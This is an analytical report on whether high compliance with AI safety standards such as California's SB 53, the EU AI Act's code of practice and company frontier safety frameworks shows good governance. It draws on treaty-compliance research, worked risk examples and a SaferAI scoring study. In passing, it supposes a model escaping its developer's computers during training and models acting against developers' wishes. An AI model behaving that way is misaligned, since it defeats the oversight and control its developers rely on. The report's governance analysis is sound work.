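# Does compliance with AI safety standards show good governance?

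## What are AI safety standards, and what does it mean to comply with one?

An AI safety standard is a stated requirement for how a company builds, tests, secures or releases an AI system. Some standards are law, others come from standards bodies, and many come from developers, the companies that train AI models. A developer complies with a standard when its conduct matches what the standard requires. Regulators and auditors count compliance in this sense. Whether a high count is evidence of good governance depends on what the standard required and on whether meeting the requirement makes anyone safer.

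Suppose a law requires every large developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan. One developer's plan commits it to test its models for dangerous abilities "where appropriate" and to "consider" the results before release, but no result, however bad, would oblige it to delay. The developer runs some tests, considers the results and releases the model. At the end of the year, the regulator confirms that the plan was published, finds no conduct that contradicts it, and records full compliance. The record is correct, because the developer did everything the law required. But someone who read only that record could not tell this developer from another whose plan would have stopped a dangerous release.

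### Four kinds of standard

Much of what now binds frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, began as company policy. A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a current example. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced such a framework, over half of them in 2025. The frameworks focus mostly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own.

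The main part of a framework is usually its capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires further safeguards or a halt. For example, a company might commit to hold back any model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus until the model has filters that reliably block such help. Some developers also refer to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The method comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering.

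The company writes its own framework and checks its own compliance, sometimes with outside evaluators. If no law requires compliance, a company that breaches its framework loses some reputation and perhaps some customers, and it remains free to rewrite the framework. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model.

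California has made this practice a legal duty. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to write, publish and follow a framework describing how they approach ten topics, from capability thresholds to the security of model weights. It sets no minimum level of safety for the framework to meet. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and is then legally bound by them. In this respect SB 53 is close to the law in the opening case, though it also requires reports of serious incidents and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly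 called it "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation. California's other laws still apply. For example, the state's suit against OpenAI, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), alleges a public nuisance and unfair business practices.

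The European Union took a different approach, with a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code that explains how developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task, can comply with it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts drafted the code in a process open to many interested parties, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, then confirmed it as an adequate way for providers (the Act's term for, roughly, developers) to demonstrate compliance. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

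Signing is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. The Commission lists twenty-one companies as signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. It can send a company a formal request for information and, if the answers fall short, evaluate the model itself (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It sent its first requests in late August 2026, within weeks of gaining enforcement powers. The penalties are much heavier than California's. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An open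 letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), objects that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

Of the four kinds of standards, technical and management standards are the most familiar to engineers and the least visible to the public. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Committees of experts from national standards bodies wrote it, and two international standards bodies published it in 2023. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit its own work and correct any problems found. It does not limit a model's capabilities. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification firm to inspect it. If the company stops meeting the standard, the firm can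 suspend or withdraw the certificate, but there are no other consequences unless a contract or law requires the certificate.

Technical standards can carry more force than this. Under EU law, a "harmonised standard" is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. Article 55 of the AI Act (*AI Act Documents*) lets providers of the most advanced models rely on codes of practice only until such a standard exists. The standards have been slow to arrive, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives this as one reason the EU postponed its duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028.

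The four kinds overlap a good deal. OpenAI's framework is a company policy, but California's SB 53 now makes breaching such a policy punishable, so the state can enforce a commitment the company made voluntarily. Still, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most initiatives to manage AI risk were voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law.

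A compliance review checks whether a developer kept to its own framework or to the law, and can be done internally or by an outside party. Compliance-focused regulation depends on such checks of whether a developer followed required procedures. Capability-focused regulation instead bases duties on what an AI system can do, though the term can also refer to duties based on how well the developer can control risk. Actual laws mix the two approaches. Under SB 53, for example, a company must follow its own framework, and that framework must say how the company sets its capability thresholds.

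### From rule to conduct to risk

Most of the argument depends on a distinction between compliance and effectiveness that comes from the study of treaties. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) defines compliance as conformity between an actor's behaviour and a rule, and effectiveness as how far the rule produces the changes in behaviour that its makers wanted. It distinguishes both from implementation, which is putting a rule into practice by passing and enforcing laws and setting up institutions. Raustiala was writing about states, but argued that the analysis applies, with minor variations, to any legal rule.

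A rule can have high compliance and almost no effect. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway. The treaties changed very little, even though states reported almost perfect compliance (evidence emerged later that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures). Rules can also bring improvement despite poor compliance. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet the air-quality limits of the US Clean Air Act, yet the number of days a year on which it exceeded the federal ozone limit fell from about 180 in the late 1980s to an estimated figure below 60 in 1999. Raustiala credits the Act with some of the improvement. The important comparison in both cases is between what the rule required and what would have happened without it.

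Stringency is how far a standard requires a developer to depart from what it would have done anyway. An invented example shows how it differs from the other two. Suppose a developer would, left to itself, spend four weeks testing a new model before release. A rule that requires three weeks is not stringent for this developer, which already complies, but a rule that requires twelve weeks is. If the developer responds to the twelve-week rule by testing for eight weeks, it has broken the rule but tested for twice as long as it otherwise would have. The extra four weeks may or may not make the model safer. If the testers spend them looking for offensive language when the danger lies in the model's ability to break into computers, the rule has changed the developer's conduct without reducing the risk.

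That last possibility is a reason to define "effectiveness" more strictly than Raustiala did. He deliberately considered only changes in behaviour, because so many causes affect a large problem that it is often impossible to isolate a treaty's part in solving it. With AI, this report is concerned with the problem itself, so from here on effectiveness means how much a standard lowers risk compared with what would have happened without it. This definition brings back the difficulty of isolating a standard's effect, which Raustiala wanted to avoid.

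To reduce harm, a rule has to change what developers do, and that change has to make some harm less likely or less severe. Stringency compares what the rule requires with what developers would have done without it, while compliance compares what it requires with what they actually do. Neither measures whether the change reduces harm, since developers can fully comply with a demanding rule that requires something irrelevant to the danger. Only effectiveness covers both the change in conduct and its effect on harm.

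Effectiveness can't be measured from a record alone, because it depends on what would have happened without the rule. Sometimes a natural experiment provides the comparison. In the 1990s Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. In the first months, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5%. Many of them were from out of state, and most residents drove much as before. This suggests that the old limit had restrained a few drivers, even though drivers commonly exceed speed limits. Without a natural experiment, an analyst has to reason about what would probably have happened. With neither the experiment nor the reasoning, Raustiala concluded, "evidence of compliance without more is largely meaningless".

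For AI, there is little evidence on the second link. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that most of the new official frameworks were too recent to tell whether they would achieve their safety aims. They also cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under a G7 scheme. Few of these organisations systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes.

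### Three ways to be compliant

A developer may have a clean record because the rule changed its conduct. For example, it may previously have released models without testing whether they could help with biological weapons, but now test them to avoid a penalty. This is what most people picture when they hear that an industry complies with its safety rules. It is the only one of the three ways in which the developer acts as it does because of the rule.

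A developer may also comply because it was already doing what the rule requires. In the opening findings of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, the legislature states that the major developers had already voluntarily made creating, using and publishing frontier frameworks an industry best practice, although not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. If a company had a framework before 2026, merely having one now is not an achievement of the law. The law did add something even for such a company, which can now be penalized for departing from its framework and must publish its reasons when it makes a material change. Compliance can also be accidental. Raustiala relates that when the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, pollution fell with output, leaving those states in perfect compliance with many environmental treaties that they had done nothing to implement. Similarly,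 a developer that cannot afford to train a large model will not break any rule about releasing one.

The remaining possibility is that the rule does not cover the conduct that matters. For example, a rule might require tests before a model goes on sale, but a model could escape from its developer's computers months earlier, during training. The developer may still have complied fully with the testing rule. Symbolic compliance often belongs in this category too. It means adopting the documents, offices and procedures a rule requires without changing the conduct the rule was meant to change. A company that appoints a head of safety whom nobody consults before a release has complied if the rule required only the appointment.

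A developer can comply with different clauses of the same law in all three ways at once. It may have started reporting incidents because the law requires it, have tested for biological risks long before the law existed, and run its riskiest experiments in a setting that no clause mentions. The regulator records the same result for each clause. Telling the three apart requires knowing what the company did before the rule, what it would be doing now without it, and where its dangers lie.

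### What "good governance" can mean

People who praise how an industry is governed may mean that officials follow sound procedures. In this sense, officials govern well when they make rules openly, apply them equally to everyone, give reasons for their decisions and allow people to contest those decisions. A record of compliance is directly relevant to some extent, because a procedure is defective if companies can ignore a rule without penalty, whatever the rule says. The regulator in the opening case may govern rather well in this sense.

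Others call governance good if it gets good results, meaning that the governed activity does less harm or carries less risk than it would have under other rules or none. We can learn almost nothing about this from the opening case, because the regulator's record would be the same whether the published plan changed nothing or prompted an engineer to run a test that caught a fault.

Rules also differ in authority, that is, in whether the people they affect have reason to accept them and the body that made them. Authority matters especially for AI because customers are not the only people at risk. Someone who has never used a chatbot could die in an epidemic that a model helped to start, without having had any say in the framework of the company that trained the model. That complaint would stand even if the framework were excellent and the company followed it completely. People have more reason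 to accept a code that independent experts draft in consultation with many parties, under a law passed by an elected parliament, even if the code turns out to have no effect on the risk.

Results are the main test in this report, because safety rules exist mainly to lower risk. The comparison between a weak standard and no standard also covers procedure and authority, because a standard that does little for safety may still have value in those respects.

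## How can everyone comply while the danger barely falls?

When a rule is easy to follow, everyone can comply and little changes. The distinction between whether a rule exists and whether it is any good is much older than AI. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), John Austin set out to separate positive law, the law that governments lay down, from things that resemble it. His best-known sentence on the subject is "The existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit another."

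*Law, morality and positivism* (2018) illustrates the point with income tax. People can argue about the merits of the Income Tax Acts, but nobody disputes that they are law. A taxpayer might agree with the philosopher Robert Nozick that taxing income amounts to a kind of slavery, since a person who pays two-fifths of her earnings works two days a week for others. That taxpayer can still file an accurate return every year. The tax office's files would show that the taxpayer complied, but not whether the tax was just.

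Austin's reasoning also applies to obedience, though his sentence does not mention it. An inspector can fully check a developer's conduct against the text of the rule without asking whether the rule does any good.

### Four combinations

A rule can be weak or strict, and compliance with it can be high or low.

| | High compliance | Low compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak rule** | Developers act much as they would have anyway, and the danger barely falls. | Developers neglect even cheap duties, perhaps from confusion, lack of means or indifference to the regulator. |
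| **Strict rule** | Developers change their conduct a good deal. The danger falls if the rule targets what causes it. | The result depends on how far developers moved towards the rule, and on what those who ignore it do instead. |

Raustiala gives two more examples of easy compliance besides the whaling quotas. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges many states not to develop nuclear weapons that they were not developing anyway, and most people would not commit murder even if it were legal. The murder example also shows that a rule's strictness depends on who is under it, since the law requires no change from most people but a great deal from the few who would otherwise kill. Similarly, a testing rule could be weak for four careful developers and strict for a fifth. If only the fifth broke it, the 80% compliance rate would not show that the one developer whose behavior the rule needed to change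 had not complied.

Low compliance with a strict rule is the hardest of these results to interpret. Los Angeles cut its smog while failing to meet the federal limits, as the previous section described. Congress went further in the Clean Water Act, requiring an end to all water pollution by 1985, which nobody could have achieved. According to Raustiala, American regulators often treat such targets as the starting point for bargaining with industry and expect a good deal of non-compliance. We can therefore learn very little from counting violations about whether the water got cleaner.

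### Can a bad rule be obeyed at all?

Lon Fuller criticized Austin's separation of law from merit in *The Morality of Law* (1964), arguing that a ruler cannot make law at all without meeting certain standards. He illustrates eight ways to fail with the story of an inept king called Rex. As *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) summarizes them, a ruler may decide every case ad hoc and so never arrive at a rule, keep the rules secret, apply them to past conduct, or write them so that nobody understands them. The rules may contradict one another, require what people cannot do, or change so often that nobody can plan by them. Officials may also enforce something different from what the ruler announced.

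Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024) explains that, in Fuller's view, each failure points to a feature that laws must have. He called these features the "inner morality" of law. The same teaching notes contrast him with H. L. A. Hart, a later philosopher who sided with Austin. For Hart, a bill could count as law simply because majorities in Congress passed it and the President signed it, whatever it contained.

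Fuller pointed out that people can obey only rules that they know about, understand and are able to follow. This is true whether or not he was right about the nature of law, and it means that the quality of a rule affects how many people obey it. If half of all developers break a rule, whoever wrote it may be at fault. High compliance counts modestly in a rule's favour, because people could hardly comply with a secret or self-contradictory one.

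The point is modest, though, because the eight conditions mostly concern a rule's form. A law requiring every developer to publish an email address for safety complaints could meet all eight and protect almost nobody. The less a rule requires, the more certain it is to meet the condition that everyone can comply with it. Vagueness can raise compliance as well as lower it. Fuller would call the vagueness of a promise to test "where appropriate", like the one in the opening case, a defect, but an inspector will have to record almost any conduct under such a promise as compliance.

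In *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, Zaelke and Higdon (2021) make a suitably modest claim about environmental law. They call the links among compliance, the rule of law and good governance essential, but not sufficient alone to achieve sustainable development.

### Why states keep most of their treaties

The most developed argument that good compliance figures can mislead comes from the study of treaties. By the mid-1990s, a group of scholars had concluded that states mostly keep their international agreements, with little threat of punishment. They inferred that further progress would come from managing treaties better, with enforcement in a minor role. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, called this group the "managerial" school. They largely accepted its observations but thought its inference was wrong.

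They explain why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing, and she counts the mistakes. She hears few in either district and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But she has not checked what the orchestras were playing, and one that is short of rehearsal time can still make few mistakes if it chooses easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

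States choose which treaties to make, and negotiators rarely spend years on one that its members will constantly break. The treaties that exist therefore tend to be ones that states find easy to keep. Statisticians call this a selection problem. Nobody can tell from a high compliance rate alone whether states would keep any treaty they signed, however demanding, or whether they sign only treaties that need little enforcement.

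Raustiala adds a reason why compliance without much effect should be more common among states than among citizens. A legislature can impose a rule on a minority that opposes it, but a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and together they can set the standard low enough to be sure of meeting it. When the standard is high, governments often wait to accept it until they are ready to comply. In this respect, a developer that writes its own safety framework is more like a state negotiating a treaty than a motorist facing a speed limit.

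Correcting for selection requires some measure of how difficult a treaty is, which Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation. Ideally, depth would be the share a treaty captures of all the benefits that perfect cooperation in that area could bring. Perfect cooperation is hard to estimate, so they instead define depth as how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Stringency is the same measure applied to developers. For a pollution treaty, an analyst would estimate what each state would have emitted without the treaty, using either its emissions when it signed or the trend in earlier years, and compare that with what the treaty permits. Downs and colleagues admit that both estimates are crude.

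A deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting. In their model, two states each benefit when the other lowers its tariffs but prefer to protect their own industries, so each would like to cheat while the other keeps the treaty. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Without a treaty, both charge tariffs of 100%. The treaty cuts both tariffs equally, and if one state cheats, the other abandons the treaty and both return to high tariffs for a set number of periods. With larger cuts, both states benefit more from keeping the treaty, but the profit from cheating grows faster, so deterring it takes a longer punishment. In a worked example, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

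In this model, a punishment works if the cheater loses at least as much from it as they gained by cheating, whether or not it matches the harm done to the other side. A regulator that bases fines on the damage a breach caused could therefore set them too low. For example, a developer that skips a month of safety testing may cause no damage on that occasion but still gain a month's lead over its competitors.

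Several treaties fit the suspicion that easy rules explain much of the good record. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based missile launchers at existing numbers, but the Americans were building none at the time and the Soviets could finish those under construction. The next agreement, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. In trade, enforcement grew stronger as the rules became more demanding. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty after the Second World War, either party to a dispute could veto a ruling, and the members authorised sanctions only once. When a later round of negotiations cut trade barriers much further, the members also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it.

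Oil tankers are a useful case because the rule changed partway through. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, which tankers had previously carried in their oil tanks. Compliance was almost perfect, which is impressive because the new tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. A port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000. It also helped that an inspector can see a tank, whereas few people witness a discharge in mid-ocean.

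Downs and colleagues concede some exceptions. Two deep arms treaties made no provision for enforcement. One eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and a later one, START, cut the strategic warheads it covered by about 40%. But the Soviet system was then coming to an end, so it is very hard to say what would have happened without the treaties. Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol of 1987, on gases that destroy the ozone layer, as shallow because most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it. That may be too harsh, since in 1990 the parties agreed to replace its target of a 50% cut by 2000 with a complete phase-out by the same date.

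### Breaches without bad intent

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, make the case for the managerial school. They assume that states have a general propensity to comply, and acknowledge that nobody can prove it. They ask, for example, how a statistician would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopt the assumption because it is useful for improving compliance, and they give three reasons to find it plausible. Officials have limited time, so they follow an established rule instead of repeatedly recalculating its costs and benefits. States help write the treaties they join, so the terms reflect some of their interests. And states, like people, generally accept that they ought to obey the law.

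If states usually mean to comply, most breaches must have another cause, and one possibility is ambiguity. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, but a treaty with the Soviet Union prohibited testing "components" of such a system. A special legal unit in the Defense Department checked each proposed test against intricate internal rules and satisfied itself that the items tested could not work as components. It applied the rules conscientiously, but they were classified, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted similar tests by the Soviet Union. An AI developer is in much the same position when it uses unpublished methods to judge whether its own model has crossed a capability threshold.

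Other breaches come from a lack of capacity. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report their consumption of the main ozone-destroying gases. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Commitments can also take time to carry out. START gave its parties seven years to complete their cuts, and checking partway through such a period may give a misleading picture of compliance. For all these problems, the managerial school recommends remedies such as better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

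Chayes and Chayes distinguish compliance from effectiveness. They themselves note that the whale population crashed because the whaling quotas were too high. They still regard compliance as a fair first approximation to effectiveness, because governments usually write treaties to reduce a problem. Downs and colleagues press the point that this holds only to the extent that the people who set the rule wanted it to make them give something up.

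The political scientist Robert Keohane surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment was inconvenient enough to raise a serious question about whether to keep it. Chayes and Chayes cite the survey to support their claim that states rarely deliberately violate their obligations. But the small number could equally mean that states rarely make inconvenient commitments.

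Downs and colleagues therefore examine the breaches. Treaties that make cheating profitable, even if few, should produce a disproportionate share of violations. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the United States could convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and it built two of nearly 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. Ambiguous terms and an inability to weigh ships are unlikely explanations. In fisheries, rich states could have afforded to monitor their fleets' catches, but saw little point in restraining their own fishermen when other states would not restrain theirs.

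The managerial account works best where breaking a rule brings little benefit. A country gains almost nothing by failing to file a report on its gas consumption, so confusion or lack of staff is the more likely cause. The enforcement account is more convincing where breaking a rule would bring a large profit. The difference matters to regulators because a fine does not clarify an unclear threshold, and a guidance note is unlikely to deter a company that has calculated that a breach would be profitable. Frontier developers can usually afford lawyers and staff, so lack of money is a poor excuse. They could still lack the technical means to comply, for instance if a law required them to prove that a model was harmless and nobody knew how.

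### When it pays to comply

The enforcement account can be put as a simple condition. Let *c* be what it costs a developer to comply, including any revenue it loses through delay. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator detects a breach, *F* the penalty, and *R* the reputational loss that the developer expects if it breaks the rule. The developer complies when

*c* < *pF* + *R*

Reputation has its own term because customers, investors and employees can punish a company that no court has fined. Reputation has long been important in theories of international cooperation, and according to Downs and Jones, it became the central element of the dominant account of how states keep agreements without a higher authority.

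Stringency affects the left-hand side. If a rule requires only what a developer would do anyway, *c* is close to zero, and the developer complies even when the fine is small and inspections are rare. As the rule requires more, *c* rises, but the right-hand side does not automatically rise with it. Compliance costs also differ between developers, so as a rule gets stricter, those with the highest costs stop complying first. Compliance rates therefore tend to fall as stringency rises, unless detection, penalties or reputational losses increase too.

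Suppose that a strict rule would cost five developers $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $60 million and $80 million. Suppose also that the regulator detects half of all breaches and fines each offender $60 million, and that each developer expects a breach to cost it $10 million in reputation. The expected cost of a breach is then 0.5 × 60 + 10, or $40 million, so three developers comply. The regulator would have to raise the fine above $100 million to get the fourth to comply, and above $140 million to get the fifth. With a fine of $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for a single violation, the expected cost of a breach falls to $10.5 million. Only one developer would comply, almost entirely to protect its reputation. But all five would comply with a weak rule that cost each of them $1 million, at any of these fines.

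The tanker rule is an exception to this tendency. Compliance improved even though the rule became more expensive to follow, because governments had also made breaches much easier to detect and much more expensive for the owner.

The condition also assumes that developers weigh the advantages and disadvantages of complying. Hovi describes a major view that states do not decide this way, and that their conduct depends largely on standard procedures, norms of appropriate behaviour and whether they see a rule as legitimate. Zaelke and Higdon distinguish a "logic of consequences" from a "logic of appropriateness", and argue that using both improves compliance more than relying on one. Both can operate inside the same company. An engineer may run a required safety test because it is on the release checklist, while the chief executive, whose main rival has just launched a product, calculates what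 the company would lose by waiting for the result. Habit is probably enough when the company gives up little by complying. Companies are more likely to calculate when a rule would hold back a valuable model, which is often when a safety rule is most needed.

### An invented example with five developers

To see how falling compliance affects the danger, suppose that each of five developers has a 10% chance of causing a disaster over some period. Assume for now that the risks are independent, so a disaster at one developer doesn't change the chance of a disaster at another. The chance that all five avoid disaster is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves about a 41% chance of at least one disaster.

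If all five developers obey a weak rule that cuts each one's risk to 9%, the chance of at least one disaster falls to 1 − 0.91⁵, or 37.6%. The regulator can truthfully report full compliance, even though the danger has fallen by just over three percentage points.

A strict rule cuts the risk to 2% for any developer that obeys it, but only three of the five do. The other two stay at 10%. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.98³ × 0.90²), or 23.8%. Anyone who ranked the two rules by their compliance rates would choose the more dangerous one. The strict rule would be slightly safer than the weak one even if only one developer obeyed it.

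| Rule | Compliance rate | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | 41.0% |
| Weak rule, all five obey | 100% | 37.6% |
| Strict rule, one obeys | 20% | 35.7% |
| Strict rule, three obey | 60% | 23.8% |
| Strict rule, all five obey | 100% | 9.6% |

These figures assume that the two developers that ignore the strict rule carry on as before, but they might become more reckless. If the rule slows down their three competitors, they could hurry to take the lead. If they hide their work from the regulator, they may also hide it from outside experts who could have spotted a fault. Once the risk at each of the two reaches about 18.6%, the strict rule is no better than the weak one, and above about 20.8% it is worse than having no rule. The weak rule, which everyone obeys, would also do slightly better than the strict one if it cut each developer's risk to 5% instead of 9%.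 The chance of a disaster would then be 22.6%.

The comparison also depends on the assumption that disasters at different developers are independent. Developers may use similar training methods or copy one another's safeguards, so a single hidden flaw could cause disasters at several of them. In the extreme case, every disaster has the same common cause, and whenever it causes a disaster at a safer developer, it also causes one at every riskier developer. The chance of at least one disaster then equals the risk at the most dangerous developer, which is 10% with no rule, 9% with the weak rule that all obey, and 10% with the strict rule that two ignore. The weak rule now reduces the danger more, because it is the only one that lowers the risk at the most dangerous developers.

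A regulator can't tell which rule leaves people safer just from how strict each rule is and how many developers comply. It would also have to know how much each rule reduces the risk at the developers that comply, how the others respond, and how likely developers are to fail for the same reason.

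## How strong are the standards that AI developers now follow?

A reader can judge much of a standard's quality from its text, before knowing whether anyone complies with it. The text shows which dangers the standard covers, what developers must do about them, and how much room they have to avoid doing it. The text alone doesn't show how effective the standard is.

### What to look for in the text

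A framework that covers only biological weapons does not restrict a developer whose model can hack into a bank. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that nine of twelve companies monitored two to four kinds of risk, and that most did not explain their choice. Cohere, a Canadian developer, explained that it left out models that act on their own or copy themselves because it considered the research on those dangers too immature.

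A standard should also state how severe a harm the developer would accept, and at what probability. The OpenAI framework that Stelling and colleagues examined counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It does not state what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. A reader therefore can't tell whether the framework would permit a release with a one-in-a-million or a one-in-ten chance of killing thousands of people.

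The duty to act needs a clear trigger. Most companies described their capability thresholds in phrases such as "meaningful uplift", without specifying how much help to an attacker is meaningful. OpenAI was more exact about models that speed up AI research. Its threshold is met when an improvement as large as the one between its models o1 and o3 takes a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, and that pace continues for several months. People could still disagree about whether two improvements were equally large, but they could compare the dates.

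A standard should be specific enough for an outsider to recognise a breach. A company that promises "robust" filters can claim that almost any filter qualifies. A promise to block 99% of a fixed set of attacks is clearly broken if the filters block fewer, but none of the twelve companies committed to a figure of that kind.

It also matters who can change a framework's text, because a requirement does little to restrain a company that can delete it when it becomes inconvenient. Finally, a framework needs to specify what happens if a model reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready. A requirement to stop could block a product launch, while a requirement only to consider options would let the developer carry on.

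Most frameworks contain something on several of these points. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists the timing of evaluations, oversight and procedures for updating the policy among the features frameworks share. But two companies can both have a section on oversight even if only one has agreed to give an outsider access.

### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

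Stelling and five colleagues carried out their study at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They published it in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. It covers the twelve companies that had published the frameworks they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for moderately good treatment and 100% for exemplary treatment. A company that wrote "we may" scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

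The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four dimensions that count equally. The last column of the table gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Lowest and highest score | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers, and working out how they could cause harm | 7% to 32% | 16% | 47% |
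| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting an acceptable level of risk and the thresholds that follow from it | 5% to 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, and checks that they still work | 5% to 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges the decision, and who audits it | 7% to 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 8% to 34% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The combined best practices score 51% in the study's summary but 54% in its results section. On either figure, a company with the median score could almost triple it by copying commitments that its competitors have already published.

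The companies scored lowest on committing to look for unknown kinds of risk. Nine of the twelve scored 0%, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control, meaning models that act against their developers' wishes, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Seven scored 0% for internal audit, and only Anthropic had a clearly dedicated executive for these risks. No company scored above 50% on halting development when safeguards fall short. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, and only if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

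The percentages depend a good deal on the choice of benchmark. AI Lab Watch, another rating project that looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and note that low scores may be natural in a field far younger than aviation or nuclear power. Some of the methods they look for may not exist yet. The researchers also had to judge, for instance, whether a passage dealt with a point "partially" or "moderately", though they published their reasons for all 780 scores. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

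A high score would not have proved that a framework was strict, because the researchers checked whether a company had committed to a practice, not how good the practice was. A company could score well for a clear threshold that was far too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers also scored only published frameworks, and a company may do more or less in private than it promises. They suggest that moving from the median to the combined best practices could make AI substantially safer, but this assumes that better frameworks are associated with lower risk.

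The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had since published fuller versions of their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. None of the nine companies in the index got a grade above C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), although the grades also cover matters such as documented harms.

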